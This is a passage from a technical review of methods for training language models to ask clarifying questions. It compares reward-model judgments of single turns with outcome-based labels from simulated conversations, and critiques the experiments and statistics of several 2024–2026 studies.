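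Two competing labelers ranked the same six questions. The reward model Starling-RM-7B-alpha used only the query and the question, so its labels are immediate-turn judgments. The likelihood labeler also used the simulated replies, but it summed the probabilities of each user's correct answer instead of checking the model's answer.

The test set was 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, in which annotators marked whether NQ-Open questions were ambiguous and listed the answers under other interpretations. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of accepted answers it found. After a clarifying question, an answer counted only if it was correct for the user who gave that reply. GPT-4 simulated the users during testing so that no model could benefit from the quirks of the simulator it had trained with.

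| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no questions | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Supervised tuning to ask | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO, reward-model labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then DPO, likelihood labels | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Then DPO, exact-match labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

(The published table prints the Llama 3 likelihood score as 359, evidently a lost decimal point.)

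Exact-match labels beat reward-model labels by 4.5, 5.6 and 4.4 points on the three base models. Compared with supervised tuning, reward-model labels raised the score by 2.4 points on Llama 2 and 0.7 on Gemma, and lowered it by 0.6 on Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues give one score per setup, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the smallest of these differences may not mean much. The advantage of exact-match labels is much less likely to be due to chance, because it is roughly the same size on all three models.

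The likelihood labels did almost as well as exact match on Llama 3 and worse than the reward model on Llama 2. Likelihood and exact match can disagree. Suppose two users want different answers. After question 1, each user's correct answer has a probability of 0.45, but a wrong answer has 0.50. After question 2, the correct answers have 0.60 and 0.10. The summed likelihood favors question 1, at 0.90 against 0.70. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, neither user gets the correct answer after question 1, and one does after question 2. Still, likelihood can distinguish questions that tie on exact match. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains on successful and failed sequences of questions, evaluates its questions with a similar measure, the log-probability that an untrained base model gives to the right response after the dialogue.

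Outcome labels needed little compute in this setting. A query with one simulated user takes twelve short generations, two for each of the six questions, compared with six scores from the reward model. The whole training set takes at least 775,000 generations, compared with about 388,000 scores. Rollouts compare far better here than in the earlier estimate of 5,320 generations for one pair, because every conversation ends after one exchange and has an answer key.

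### Where the gain comes from

Exact match had a larger lead over the reward model on unambiguous questions, where there should be nothing to clarify, than on ambiguous ones. On the 788 unambiguous test questions, it led by 7.3 points for Llama 2, 6.7 for Llama 3 and 6.8 for Gemma, compared with 2.5, 5.0 and 2.9 on the 1,172 ambiguous ones.

This is partly because only about 10% of NQ-Open's training queries have more than one distinct answer. The rest had, in effect, a single simulated user. With no second interpretation to distinguish, the exact-match label rewarded whichever question helped the answering model reach that user's answer.

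The simulated users probably explain another part. Both the simulator in training and GPT-4 in testing see the answer that the user wants, and their replies can reveal some of it. For a test query about when the *Sea of Monsters* movie came out, the trained Llama 2 model asked whether the user meant the film released in 2013 or 2022. The simulated user chose 2013, and the model gave the right date, 7 August 2013. A model that answered directly had said March 2010. In another case, the model asked which individual or organization won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014. The simulated user replied "The individuals who won", and the model named both winners, while the direct answer had named one.

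Zhang and colleagues threw out test replies that contained the full answer, but their filter let through hints such as a year or a plural. A real person who wants to know when a film came out often can't supply the year. Every model that asks questions gets such hints at test time, but exact-match labels also favor questions that elicit them, and there is no reason to expect the reward model's labels to do the same. The experiments don't show how much of the gap this accounts for. The 2.5 to 5.0 points on ambiguous questions are a safer estimate of the gain from better clarification, though hints may have inflated that too.

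The supervised training data also affected scores. GPT-4 wrote half of the supervised examples from answers that human annotators listed and half from answers that Llama 2 guessed. With exact-match labels in all three cases, Llama 2 scored 25.9 after tuning on the human half, 28.3 after the model half and 32.8 after both. Changing the supervised data moved Llama 2's score by as much as changing the labeler did. Llama 3 and Gemma varied by less than two points.

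### Complete but presumptuous answers

Zhang and colleagues suspect that turn-by-turn ranking favors complete but presumptuous answers, and annotation rules lend this some support. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preferences, tell annotators to penalize answers that are too short and miss important information. An annotator who applied that rule to a clarifying question would mark it down, because it is short and contains none of the information the user requested.

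The comparison of three labelers does not test the suspected bias toward presumptuous answers, because the reward model ranked only clarifying questions. It failed by picking the less useful ones. Testing for the bias would require adding direct answers to the reward model's candidates and counting how often it ranked them first. Zhang and colleagues mixed questions and direct answers in another experiment, but used only exact-match labels.

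Indirect evidence fits the suspicion. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed either the goal or both the goal and most of the details. They gave these requests to seven models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters. When only the goal was missing, GPT-5.4 asked a question on 1.6% of requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8.8%. Even when most of the details were missing too, no model asked on more than 11% of requests. A system prompt that encouraged questions raised the rate of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 1.6% to 38.4%, so the model could ask questions but normally didn't.

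Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute the tendency to answer without asking clarifying questions to later training that rewards direct answers. But supervised examples in which the assistant always answers would produce the same tendency, and the researchers did not vary the preference labels to separate the two causes.

### The tie rule, and learning when to ask

Asking a clarifying question every time is tiresome for users who were clear the first time, so Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained a model that could either ask or answer. Its candidates were the six questions and one direct answer, which was the same for every simulated user. They ranked all seven by exact match and preferred the direct answer when a question tied with it.

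With one accepted answer, the label favors a clarifying question only when the direct answer is wrong and the question leads to a right one. It favors answering when the direct answer is right, because no question can do better, and when both lead to a wrong answer, because they tie at zero and ties go to answering. The label therefore depends on what the model knows as well as on whether the query is ambiguous, so a model that knows none of the answers to an ambiguous query will learn to guess.

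The rule also gives almost no weight to the user's time. If a direct answer satisfies one of five simulated users and a question satisfies two, the question wins, although all five had to write another message. A developer could subtract a fixed penalty per question, so that asking wins only when the margin exceeds the penalty. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarification, scores models this way, which changes their ranking. Llama 4 Scout reached a reasonable success rate but a much lower reward after deductions, while GPT-4.1 did well on reward because its deductions were small.

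The model that could choose between asking and answering directly had F1 scores of 24.3 on Llama 2, 29.1 on Llama 3 and 24.6 on Gemma, about 3 to 4 points above always answering directly. It averaged 1.56 to 1.61 assistant turns per query, against 2 for a model that always asks. Its F1 was 8.5, 7.4 and 9.3 points lower, respectively, than with always asking under exact-match labels. It also scored below a model given plain supervised tuning to ask.

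Most of the model's modest gain came from asking questions at all, rather than from choosing which queries to ask about. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same share of questions but assigned them to queries at random, F1 fell by only 0.6 to 1.0 points. On Llama 2, the model's choices agreed with human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for the random assignment. It was better at recognizing queries it could safely answer, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4%. A separate classifier trained on the ambiguity labels agreed with people more often, at 59.0%, but gave a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. Predicting which queries people consider ambiguous is evidently not the same as predicting when a question will improve a particular model's answers.

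Even with the tie rule, the Llama 2 version went from asking clarifying questions on 12% of queries before preference training to 56% after it.

### Who answers after the question

Exact-match labels score a question by the answer the separate answering model gives after the reply, so they measure a branch's value for a pair of models. A deployed assistant is normally a single model. To get a single model, Zhang, Knox and Choi averaged the weight changes of the questioner and the answerer. This lowered F1 from 32.8 to 28.7 on Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 on Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 on Gemma. On Llama 2, the merged model scored 0.4 points higher than the reward-model version, which still had a separate answerer.

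Models also struggle with the answering turn in other settings. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B without preference labels on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables. Before tuning, the models almost never asked when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they chose the right action on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns, with almost no loss on clear ones. But even when they chose correctly on ambiguous turns, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time.

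Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the bottleneck, but some of those failures come from the clarifying question. Their simulated user returned "irrelevant" whenever the model's question differed in meaning from the dataset's, so a model could correctly decide to ask, ask the wrong question, and never get the information.

Zhang, Knox and Choi's setting also favors outcome labels because each conversation has at most one question and each answer is a few words that either match or don't. They acknowledge that a second question may help after the first reply, and that an assistant could sometimes list several answers when a question has only a few readings. For the football question in the first section, a two-line reply with both season openers would have been better than either branch, but a labeler can only choose among the candidates it has.

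The experiments also use an off-the-shelf reward model in place of annotators, so the 4.4 to 5.6 point gap is relative to one particular judge. A stronger model or a patient person might better predict where a question leads. Having people answer the questions and then rank the results has only been proposed.

### Checking the action first and the outcome second

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, combine an immediate check with an outcome check in a method called Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT). ACT needs a dataset of conversations in which every assistant turn is labeled with its dialogue act, here either asking for clarification or answering.

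The first phase builds starting pairs, using the dataset's own reply as the chosen turn. Gemini Ultra 1.0 writes the rejected turn as a reply to the same prefix. If the dataset's reply is a question, the rejected turn is a direct answer, and vice versa.

In the second phase, the model in training replaces parts of these pairs with its own output.

1. The model writes a reply to the prefix.
2. A classifier, which is a prompted Gemini model, decides whether the reply asks or answers. If the act differs from the dataset's, the reply becomes the rejected turn, and nothing more happens.
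3. If the act is right and the reply is a question, a simulated user responds and the model continues until it gives an answer.
4. A task-specific test compares the final answer with the correct one. A good enough result becomes the chosen side of the pair, and a poor one becomes the rejected side.
5. DPO updates the model, and the cycle repeats with new pairs.

In an example from PACIFIC, a user asks for the total liabilities of a company called IMFT, and the table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. Since the dataset marks the request as ambiguous, a reply of "$909" fails at step 2. If the model asks which year, the simulated user says 2018. The question then wins if the model answers $1,305 and loses if it reads the wrong column, so a good question can be rejected because the model later answered incorrectly.

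ACT labels a response as losing, without running a simulation, if its action doesn't match the dataset's annotation. This includes a direct answer that happens to guess right on an ambiguous request, and a needless question that would have led to the right answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi penalize questions very little, whereas ACT rejects every question where the dataset calls for an answer. The method depends on those annotations being right, which Chen and colleagues name as its biggest limitation.

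"Learning to Clarify" tests a method called ACT (Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training) by tuning Zephyr 7B, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations. With 50 conversations from the PACIFIC dataset, ACT reached a macro F1 of 82.2 for choosing the right action, compared with 69.0 for supervised tuning. Macro F1 gives the rarer action as much weight as the common one. For answers that followed a clarifying question, ACT's F1 was 57.2, compared with 43.5 for supervised tuning.

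ACT's advantage over supervised tuning shrinks as training data grows. On AmbigSQL, a task of writing database queries, the share of correct results after clarification was 38.1% for ACT and 13.9% for supervised tuning when each was trained on 50 conversations. With 250 conversations, the shares were 53.0% and 50.7%. Supervised tuning on all 14,000 conversations reached 60.4%.

ACT also beat ordinary DPO in most comparisons, but this is weak evidence about immediate-turn judgments because no judge compared the replies in DPO's training pairs. The chosen reply always came from Gemini Ultra 1.0 and the rejected one from the smaller Gemini Pro 1.0.

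The more useful comparison removes parts of ACT, again with 50 PACIFIC conversations. The last two columns give F1 scores for final answers.

| Version | Choice of action, macro F1 | All conversations | After a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| Starting pairs only | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| Own replies, action check only | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Own replies, action and outcome checks | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

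Adding the outcome check barely improved the decision to ask a clarifying question. It raised the quality of answers after a clarifying question by 7.1 points, but most conversations in PACIFIC need no such question, so the gain across all conversations was 1.7 points. Supervised tuning scored within 0.6 points of the full method across all conversations. These are single scores from a very small training set.

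The 7.1-point difference may not come from better labels for questions, either. In Chen and colleagues' pseudocode, the pair includes the whole simulated exchange, with the final answer. If their code does the same, removing the simulation also removes training on answering after clarification, the skill that improved. Each label is also noisy because it rests on one simulated exchange.

### Successors from 2026

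Both studies used models that are now old, and later studies have not repeated their comparisons on newer ones. Later studies have still used what follows a question to score it, but usually with a different training method and task. The closest thing to a new test of immediate against outcome signals is DialogGRPO, the training method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*.

For each request, Zhang, Bao and colleagues know which pieces of information they removed. A strong model, GLM-5.1, sees the missing pieces and proposes several questions at each point in the conversation. A simulated user answers them, and each useful reply opens a new state from which GLM-5.1 proposes more. The result is a map of possible conversations, built once before training. Each question *e* then gets a reward with two parts:

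$$R(e) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\big) + \alpha \min(|\Delta_e|, \delta_{\max})$$

The first part, the outcome signal, is an average over *K* paths through the map that continue from the question. Each path's score is the F1 of the final answer's coverage of the user's needs, minus a penalty λ for each of the path's *L_k* turns. The second part, the immediate signal, is the number of new pieces of information Δ_e that the question brought out, capped at δ_max and weighted by α.

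Training then adjusts each question's probability according to how its reward compares with the rewards of the other questions at the same point. Unlike DPO, this method uses the rewards themselves, but it divides the differences between them by their spread within the group. In a group of only two questions, a small gap in reward would therefore produce the same pair of weights as a large one.

Removing one part at a time from the reward for Qwen3.5-27B gave these results on requests without a clear goal and on fully vague ones:

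| Reward | Answer coverage, goal unclear | Answer coverage, fully vague | Pieces recovered per turn, goal unclear | Pieces recovered per turn, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Immediate only | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Outcome only | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The immediate signal here is better than any judge could supply, because it is an exact count of the hidden pieces a question recovered. Training on it alone still lowered answer coverage by 0.06 to 0.07. Training on outcomes alone lowered coverage by 0.01 on fully vague requests and by 0.04 where only the goal was unclear, a larger loss than "largely unchanged" suggests.

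If the branch values were exact, the immediate part should add nothing, but they are approximate. They average a limited number of paths, which run through questions from GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 had access to what was missing, while the model in training has to infer it.

Some of the improvement in coverage does not come from asking questions. On requests that already contained all the information, the trained model asked a question only 5.2% of the time, yet its coverage was 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the untrained model. Training evidently also taught it to write answers that score higher on the metric. Comparing the three reward versions with each other is safer than comparing them with the untrained model, since all three went through the same kind of training.

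The habit of asking partly carried over to AmbigQA, which the models had not trained on. Qwen3.5-27B's rate of asking on ambiguous questions rose from 1.1% to 16.3%, and Gemma 3 27B's rose from 1.1% to 34.4%. GPT-5.4 asked on 5.1%. These rates measure only whether the models asked, so they can't be compared with the answer scores that Zhang, Knox and Choi reported. The simulated users were fully cooperative, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound.

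Training a model with simulated users can make it more helpful to real ones. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from full descriptions of images and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by asking questions. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the final description. It applied to the whole dialogue, and no single turn was labeled. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the model had to ask its most valuable questions first.

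In a preregistered study, 76 people then used the assistant in 456 sessions to reproduce reference images. They matched the images significantly better with the trained model than with the original, and with fewer questions and less time. The study did not include a model trained on immediate-turn labels, so it supports outcome training but does not show which kind of label is better.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) scores clarifying questions for software engineering tasks without running a rollout for each one. Its reward gives equal weight to four properties of a set of questions: whether the issue description already answers them, whether they are generic, whether the user could answer them, and whether they concern the kinds of information that matter. The weights for the last property come from an earlier experiment that measured how much each kind of missing information hurt task success.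 Outcomes therefore affect the reward only through these category averages. However, a question in a usually unimportant category scores low even in the rare conversation where success depends on the answer.

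## Training experiments that vary how far ahead the label looks

A clarifying question about a fact succeeds or fails within one exchange, but editing a document or counseling a smoker takes many, so a developer who wants outcome labels for these longer conversations has to decide how many future turns to simulate. Two research groups have trained dialogue models at more than one look-ahead depth, one on document editing and the other on counseling. A group working on health coaching looked only a short way ahead but sampled many continuations.

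### How COLLABLLM scores a reply

Wu and colleagues estimate the branch value of an assistant turn by simulating three futures and averaging their scores. Each future runs for at most *w* turns, where a turn is one user message and one assistant reply. The window *w* is the look-ahead depth, and it exists to limit the cost. For a user with goal *g*, the score of a conversation *t* has three parts:

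$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(t, y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1] + J(t)$$

*S* scores the latest solution in the conversation against a reference solution *y_g*. For documents it is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. For code it is the share of programs that pass their tests, and for mathematics it is whether the final answer is correct. The middle term penalizes everything the user has to read and write, and *J* is a model judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how interactive the conversation was.

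Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents, so the length penalty reaches its cap at 10,000 tokens, and to 0.0005 for code and mathematics, where it reaches the cap at 2,000. A coding conversation of 1,300 tokens, about average for their trained models, loses 0.65, which is most of the reward for a correct program. In mathematics, even the model with the shortest conversations averaged 2,370 tokens, so a typical complete conversation is past the cap and further length adds no penalty.

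The training pairs came from simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant and GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn GPT-4o wrote several replies, which were labeled chosen or rejected based on their rewards, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. With a window of two, scoring one candidate takes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 generations, or 24 for a pair, plus the calls to the judge. The three datasets contain 7,457 turns, so labeling them took about 179,000 generations if each turn had two candidates.

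Labels based on three rollouts per candidate reply are noisy. If each rollout were scored pass or fail, and two replies had true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, three rollouts each would rank the better reply first only about 59% of the time, with ties broken at random. Graded scores vary less, but the margins in the datasets still need to be read with caution. On the coding task, chosen replies had an average reward of 0.494 and rejected ones 0.207, a gap of 0.287. Two equally good replies would show the same average gap if the rewards of single rollouts had a standard deviation of 0.44, which is less than the 0.5 of a coin toss scored 0 or 1.

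GPT-4o wrote the later turns, so the labels also reflect how valuable each branch is when GPT-4o continues it. The model in training, Llama 3.1 8B, was much weaker. Wu and colleagues addressed this in a second, online stage, in which the model in training plays the assistant in its own simulations.

### Immediate rewards against windows of one, two and three turns

Wu and colleagues compared look-ahead windows on the document task, with 100 published articles as the goals. They trained with six rewards. The three immediate rewards were a helpfulness score from a model judge, the BLEU score of the reply alone, and the full score *R\** with a window of zero. The other three were *R\** with windows of one, two and three turns.

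The six BLEU scores are all between 0.365 and 0.373. Interactivity ranges from 0.54 to 0.70, and length from 1,840 to 2,190 tokens per conversation. Wu and colleagues report that the look-ahead rewards consistently outperformed the immediate ones on all three measures.

The BLEU result is weak support for looking ahead. The untrained model scored 0.322. Training with the worst of the six rewards added 0.043, and training with the best added only 0.008 more. If BLEU has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across documents, an average over 100 documents has a standard error of 0.01, which is larger than the difference between the best and worst rewards. Comparing the rewards document by document would be more sensitive, but 0.008 is a small gain for 12 extra generations per candidate.

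The differences in interactivity and length are larger, but they come partly from the content of the rewards. The full score includes terms for both, while the helpfulness mark and the plain BLEU score include neither, so models trained on those weren't directly rewarded for being brief or engaging. The full score with a window of zero is the one reward that differs from the look-ahead versions only in how far ahead it looks. But it undervalues clarifying questions, which contain no document and so get almost nothing for BLEU, however useful the answer would be. A good judge of single turns could give such questions credit.

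One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows how the helpfulness judge used that freedom. A user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a language-processing library. Reply A immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. Reply B asks which NLTK version and word splitter the user wants and whether the function should handle errors, and says that punctuation will stay unless the user objects.

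The judge scores A higher because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on the task metric, since A's code is wrong and B has no code. B scores slightly higher than A on the full score with a window of zero and clearly higher on the look-ahead rewards, with the largest gaps at windows of two and three turns. In branch B, the simulated user answers B's questions, and the next reply is a function that passes every test. The simulated user in branch A corrects A's assumptions one by one, and the final function still fails.

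The helpfulness judge's prompt describes what the user wants, so this judge had more information than an ordinary immediate-turn judge. It still preferred A because its rubric scores replies on whether they provide "actionable, relevant, and sufficient information", and at that point B provides none. Wu and colleagues chose this single pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the two kinds of label disagree.

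They chose a window of two turns as the best balance for training at scale. Results generally improved as the window grew, but a window of three needs 18 generations per candidate instead of 12. The training dialogues averaged between 4.6 and 5.3 turns, so a window of three from the first turn already covers most of the conversation. The choice of two may not carry over to longer conversations.

### Results against untrained and prompted models

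The rest of the evidence for COLLABLLM comes from comparisons with the untrained model, with and without a prompt that encourages questions. The table gives the main results, with interactivity averaged over the three tasks on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Documents, BLEU × 100 | Code, % passing | Mathematics, % correct | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37 |
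| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47 |
| Supervised tuning on chosen replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56 |
| Supervised tuning, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 57 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 60 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% gain in task performance, the average relative improvement of online DPO over the prompted model. The trained model solved 33 of 200 mathematics problems, compared with the prompted model's 25, and 78 of 600 coding problems, compared with 66. Each difference is little more than one standard error. The interactivity gain is much larger, but the judge's rubric gives its top mark to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, and the training reward also included an interactivity mark.

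Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward itself, so it keeps the information about margins that DPO discards. It did better than DPO on documents and code but worse on mathematics. After the online stage, which replaced GPT-4o's futures with the model's own, BLEU rose by 0.4 and the model solved four more coding problems and two more mathematics problems. Any benefit from more accurate branch values was therefore small, and some of it may have come from the extra training.

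Wu and colleagues found a drawback when they tested the coding-trained model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories in which some questions can be read in two ways. For instance, after a story about a family's trip to the zoo, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to the family leaving the zoo or to the grandparents going home. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer it otherwise.

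| Model | Right action, ambiguous | Right action, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| COLLABLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

After training, the model asked a clarifying question more than three times as often when one was needed, but its rate of needless questions also nearly tripled, from 9.6% to 27.7%. Wu and colleagues describe accuracy on clear questions as still high and point to the average accuracy across ambiguous and clear questions, which rises from 53.3% to 62.6%. That average weights the two kinds of question equally. The gain shrinks as the share of clear questions grows, and COLLABLLM picks the right action more often than the untrained model only when at least about a third of questions are ambiguous.

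The simulated users in training probably contributed to this. They were prompted to start with vague requests and save effort, so most opening messages left out something a question could bring out. Asking therefore has a high branch value nearly everywhere, and a model has little chance to learn when not to ask. To discourage needless questions, Zhang, Knox and Choi broke ties in favor of direct answers. In COLLABLLM only the length penalty discourages them, and only weakly, because a short question and a short reply use few tokens. No model trained on immediate rewards was tested on Abg-CoQA, so the side effect could come from the look-ahead, the interactivity term or the simulated users.

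Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with the untrained model, the prompted model or COLLABLLM. Of COLLABLLM users, 56.9% rated the final document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those using the untrained model. The assistant was rated highly engaging by 63.8% of COLLABLLM users and 42.6% of those using the untrained model. COLLABLLM users also spent 10.4% less time than people using the untrained model and 15.6% less than people using the prompted one.

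The percentages fit groups of 58 people for COLLABLLM and 61 for the untrained model. At those sizes, the gap is about two standard errors for document ratings and two and a half for engagement, so the preference for COLLABLLM is probably real. But the study doesn't show that look-ahead caused it, because neither rival had been trained on immediate rewards. COLLABLLM had also learned from replies written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and supervised tuning on those replies alone raised its interactivity score from 37 to 56. An assistant trained with GPT-4o's replies and a helpfulness judge might have pleased the participants as much. One participant complained of having to repeat information to COLLABLLM, which matches the Abg-CoQA result.

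### Zero or five steps ahead in counseling

Baruch and colleagues tested look-ahead depth on motivational interviewing conversations, which are much longer. They posted the work in 2026 but used older models, with Llama-2-7B as the counselor and GPT-3.5 for everything else. The counselor had no instruction tuning or supervised examples, so all its improvement over the untrained version came from the preference pairs.

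Each step in their algorithm is one message, and the patient speaks first. At depth 5, a candidate reply is followed by five alternating messages, three from the patient and two from the counselor. This lookahead is close in length to Wu and colleagues' two-turn window, but it covers a smaller part of the conversation, which averaged 43.7 turns with the untrained counselor. Each candidate gets only one continuation, so one unlucky patient reply can reverse a label.

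At depth 0, GPT-3.5 still fills in questionnaires about the whole conversation, which ends with the candidate reply, rather than judging which of two replies is better. Most of the conversation is identical for all the candidates, so a single reply can only shift the answers slightly. The questions also ask about the patient's experience, such as how satisfied the patient was overall and whether the patient learned anything, but at depth 0 the patient has not yet reacted to the new reply. At depth 5 the evaluator sees three more patient messages, so a reply can win because it leads the simulated patient to sound pleased.

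The threshold of 0.1 removes ties and near-ties but keeps a pair that differs by one point on one satisfaction question. The satisfaction and working alliance questionnaires each make up half of the overall score, however many questions they have. The satisfaction questionnaire has 5 questions, so a one-point difference on one of them changes the overall score by 1/5 ÷ 2 = 0.1. The working alliance questionnaire, about the relationship between counselor and patient, has 17 questions, so a one-point difference changes the overall score by only about 0.03, and it takes four such differences to reach the threshold.

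Baruch and colleagues trained each version in seven rounds, with new pairs from the latest model each time. After each round they ran 96 test conversations. The untrained model averaged 3.453.

| Training round | Depth 0 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.657 | 3.710 |
| 2 | 3.593 | 3.794 |
| 3 | 3.682 | 3.866 |
| 4 | 3.777 | 3.793 |
| 5 | 3.611 | 3.942 |
| 6 | 3.644 | 3.884 |
| 7 | 3.565 | 3.982 |

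The statistical tests used the best model at each depth, from round 4 at depth 0 and round 7 at depth 5. Both clearly beat the untrained model. The difference between the two was 0.206 (95% interval −0.019 to 0.431, p = 0.081), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. By questionnaire, the difference was significant for working alliance (p = 0.032) but not for satisfaction (p = 0.21). The tests correct for comparing three models but not for comparing them on several measures, so the working alliance result deserves less confidence than its p-value alone would justify.

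Picking the best of seven rounds further complicates the comparison, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate that round's true average. At depth 0, the seven averages have a standard deviation of 0.07. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08, given 96 conversations per model and scores with a standard deviation of about 0.8 between conversations. So round 4 at depth 0 may be no better than the other rounds, and training beyond the first round had no detectable effect at that depth.

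The full table supports look-ahead more strongly than the published test does. Depth 5 scored higher than depth 0 in all seven rounds, averaging 3.85 against 3.65. Its scores also tended to rise over the rounds, while those at depth 0 did not. If Baruch and colleagues had decided in advance to compare the final models, they would have found a gap of 0.417, more than four standard errors. But each round built on the previous round's model, so the seven rounds amount to one training run per depth. A second run with different random choices could widen or close the gap.

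The two runs differ in their prefixes as well as their labels, because the training conversation continues from the winning reply after each decision. Deeper look-ahead may help by producing better conversations to train on, regardless of how accurately the pairs are labeled. Separating the two effects would require a run in which both depths label the same set of prefixes.

GPT-3.5 played the patient, labeled the pairs and scored the test conversations, using the same questionnaires each time. The results therefore show that depth 5 is better at producing conversations that GPT-3.5 rates highly, with patients that GPT-3.5 plays. Human ratings agreed moderately with GPT-3.5's. Some of the questionnaire items fit poorly with motivational interviewing, the method being taught. It is meant to be collaborative, but the working alliance questionnaire gives credit when "the therapist took charge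 of the conversation". The counselor from round 7 at depth 5 finished in 34.4 turns on average, against 38.4 for the best one at depth 0, but that difference was not significant either. Baruch and colleagues leave "whether and why" look-ahead helps in counseling to future work.

### Several client replies for each coaching turn

Long and colleagues used their simulation budget differently. In their health-coaching trees, the conversation runs normally up to a selected coach turn, where the coach writes three candidate replies. The client writes three responses to each, the coach writes three replies to each of those, and the client again writes three responses to each. Each tree therefore has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 messages and 81 paths.

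The model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marks three skills from a manual for rating motivational interviews. They are cultivating change talk (drawing out the client's own reasons to change), softening sustain talk (the client's arguments for staying the same), and empathy. The judge first classifies the client's state, for example as ambivalent or emotional. It then gives each sentence of the coach's message one of 17 labels, such as open question or unsolicited advice, and finally reasons its way to the marks. This order makes the marks depend on what the client has just said, since a good question for an engaged client may come too early for an upset one.

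The total for a first-level coach message includes a discounted average of what follows, which in this tree covers nine later coach messages across three client reactions. A reply that works only for some reactions therefore gets less credit than it would from a single continuation where the client responds well.

However, the look-ahead is short. The judge scores only the coach's messages, so if the tree ends with the 81 client messages, the 27 coach messages at the second level have no later coach turn to score. Their totals are just their own scores, and any pairs made from them carry immediate-turn labels. Each group of three candidates can give up to three pairs. There is one group at the first level and nine at the second, so up to 27 of the 30 possible pairs in a tree involve no look-ahead.

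A pair enters the training set only if the chosen reply is at least as good on all three skills and better on at least one. This rule, Pareto dominance, avoids having to weigh empathy against change talk, but it also excludes every pair in which each reply is better on a different skill. Long and colleagues describe comparing messages at the same level of the tree. However, DPO's derivation requires the two messages to share a prefix, and only messages with the same parent do.

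The three methods use similar amounts of compute per candidate but divide it differently. The last column shows the number of generations needed to reach the last message that affects the candidate's score.

| Method | Continuations per candidate | Distance ahead | Generations per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 2 exchanges | 12 |
| Baruch and colleagues, depth 5 | 1 | 5 messages | 5 |
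| Long and colleagues, first level | 9, in groups of 3 | 1 exchange | 12 |

For the same 12 generations, Wu and colleagues could have simulated six futures of one exchange each or two futures of three exchanges. More futures reduce the label noise, and longer ones reduce the bias from stopping early. When candidates differ mostly in how the user reacts straight away, more short futures are the better choice. When the benefit of an early reply appears only later, as in the counseling runs, extra short rollouts measure the wrong thing more precisely. Testing different depths with a fixed number of generations would show which split works best for a given task. Comparing windows of one, two and three exchanges with the same number of futures confounds depth with compute, because longer windows use more generations.

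### Who plays the client

Long and colleagues' ablation changes how the simulated client is trained but keeps the shape of the tree the same. In the full method, the client trains on the same trees as the coach with the preferences reversed, so it learns to write messages that the coach handles badly. In the ablation, the client stops training after supervised tuning and only the coach continues.

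Both coaches were then tested with the same client on 20 personas new to both. On a 1-to-5 scale averaged over the three skills, the coach trained with an adapting client improved from 2.80 after the first round to 4.25 after the twelfth. The coach trained with the frozen client leveled off and scored 3.10 after twelve rounds. Supervised tuning alone scored 2.57.

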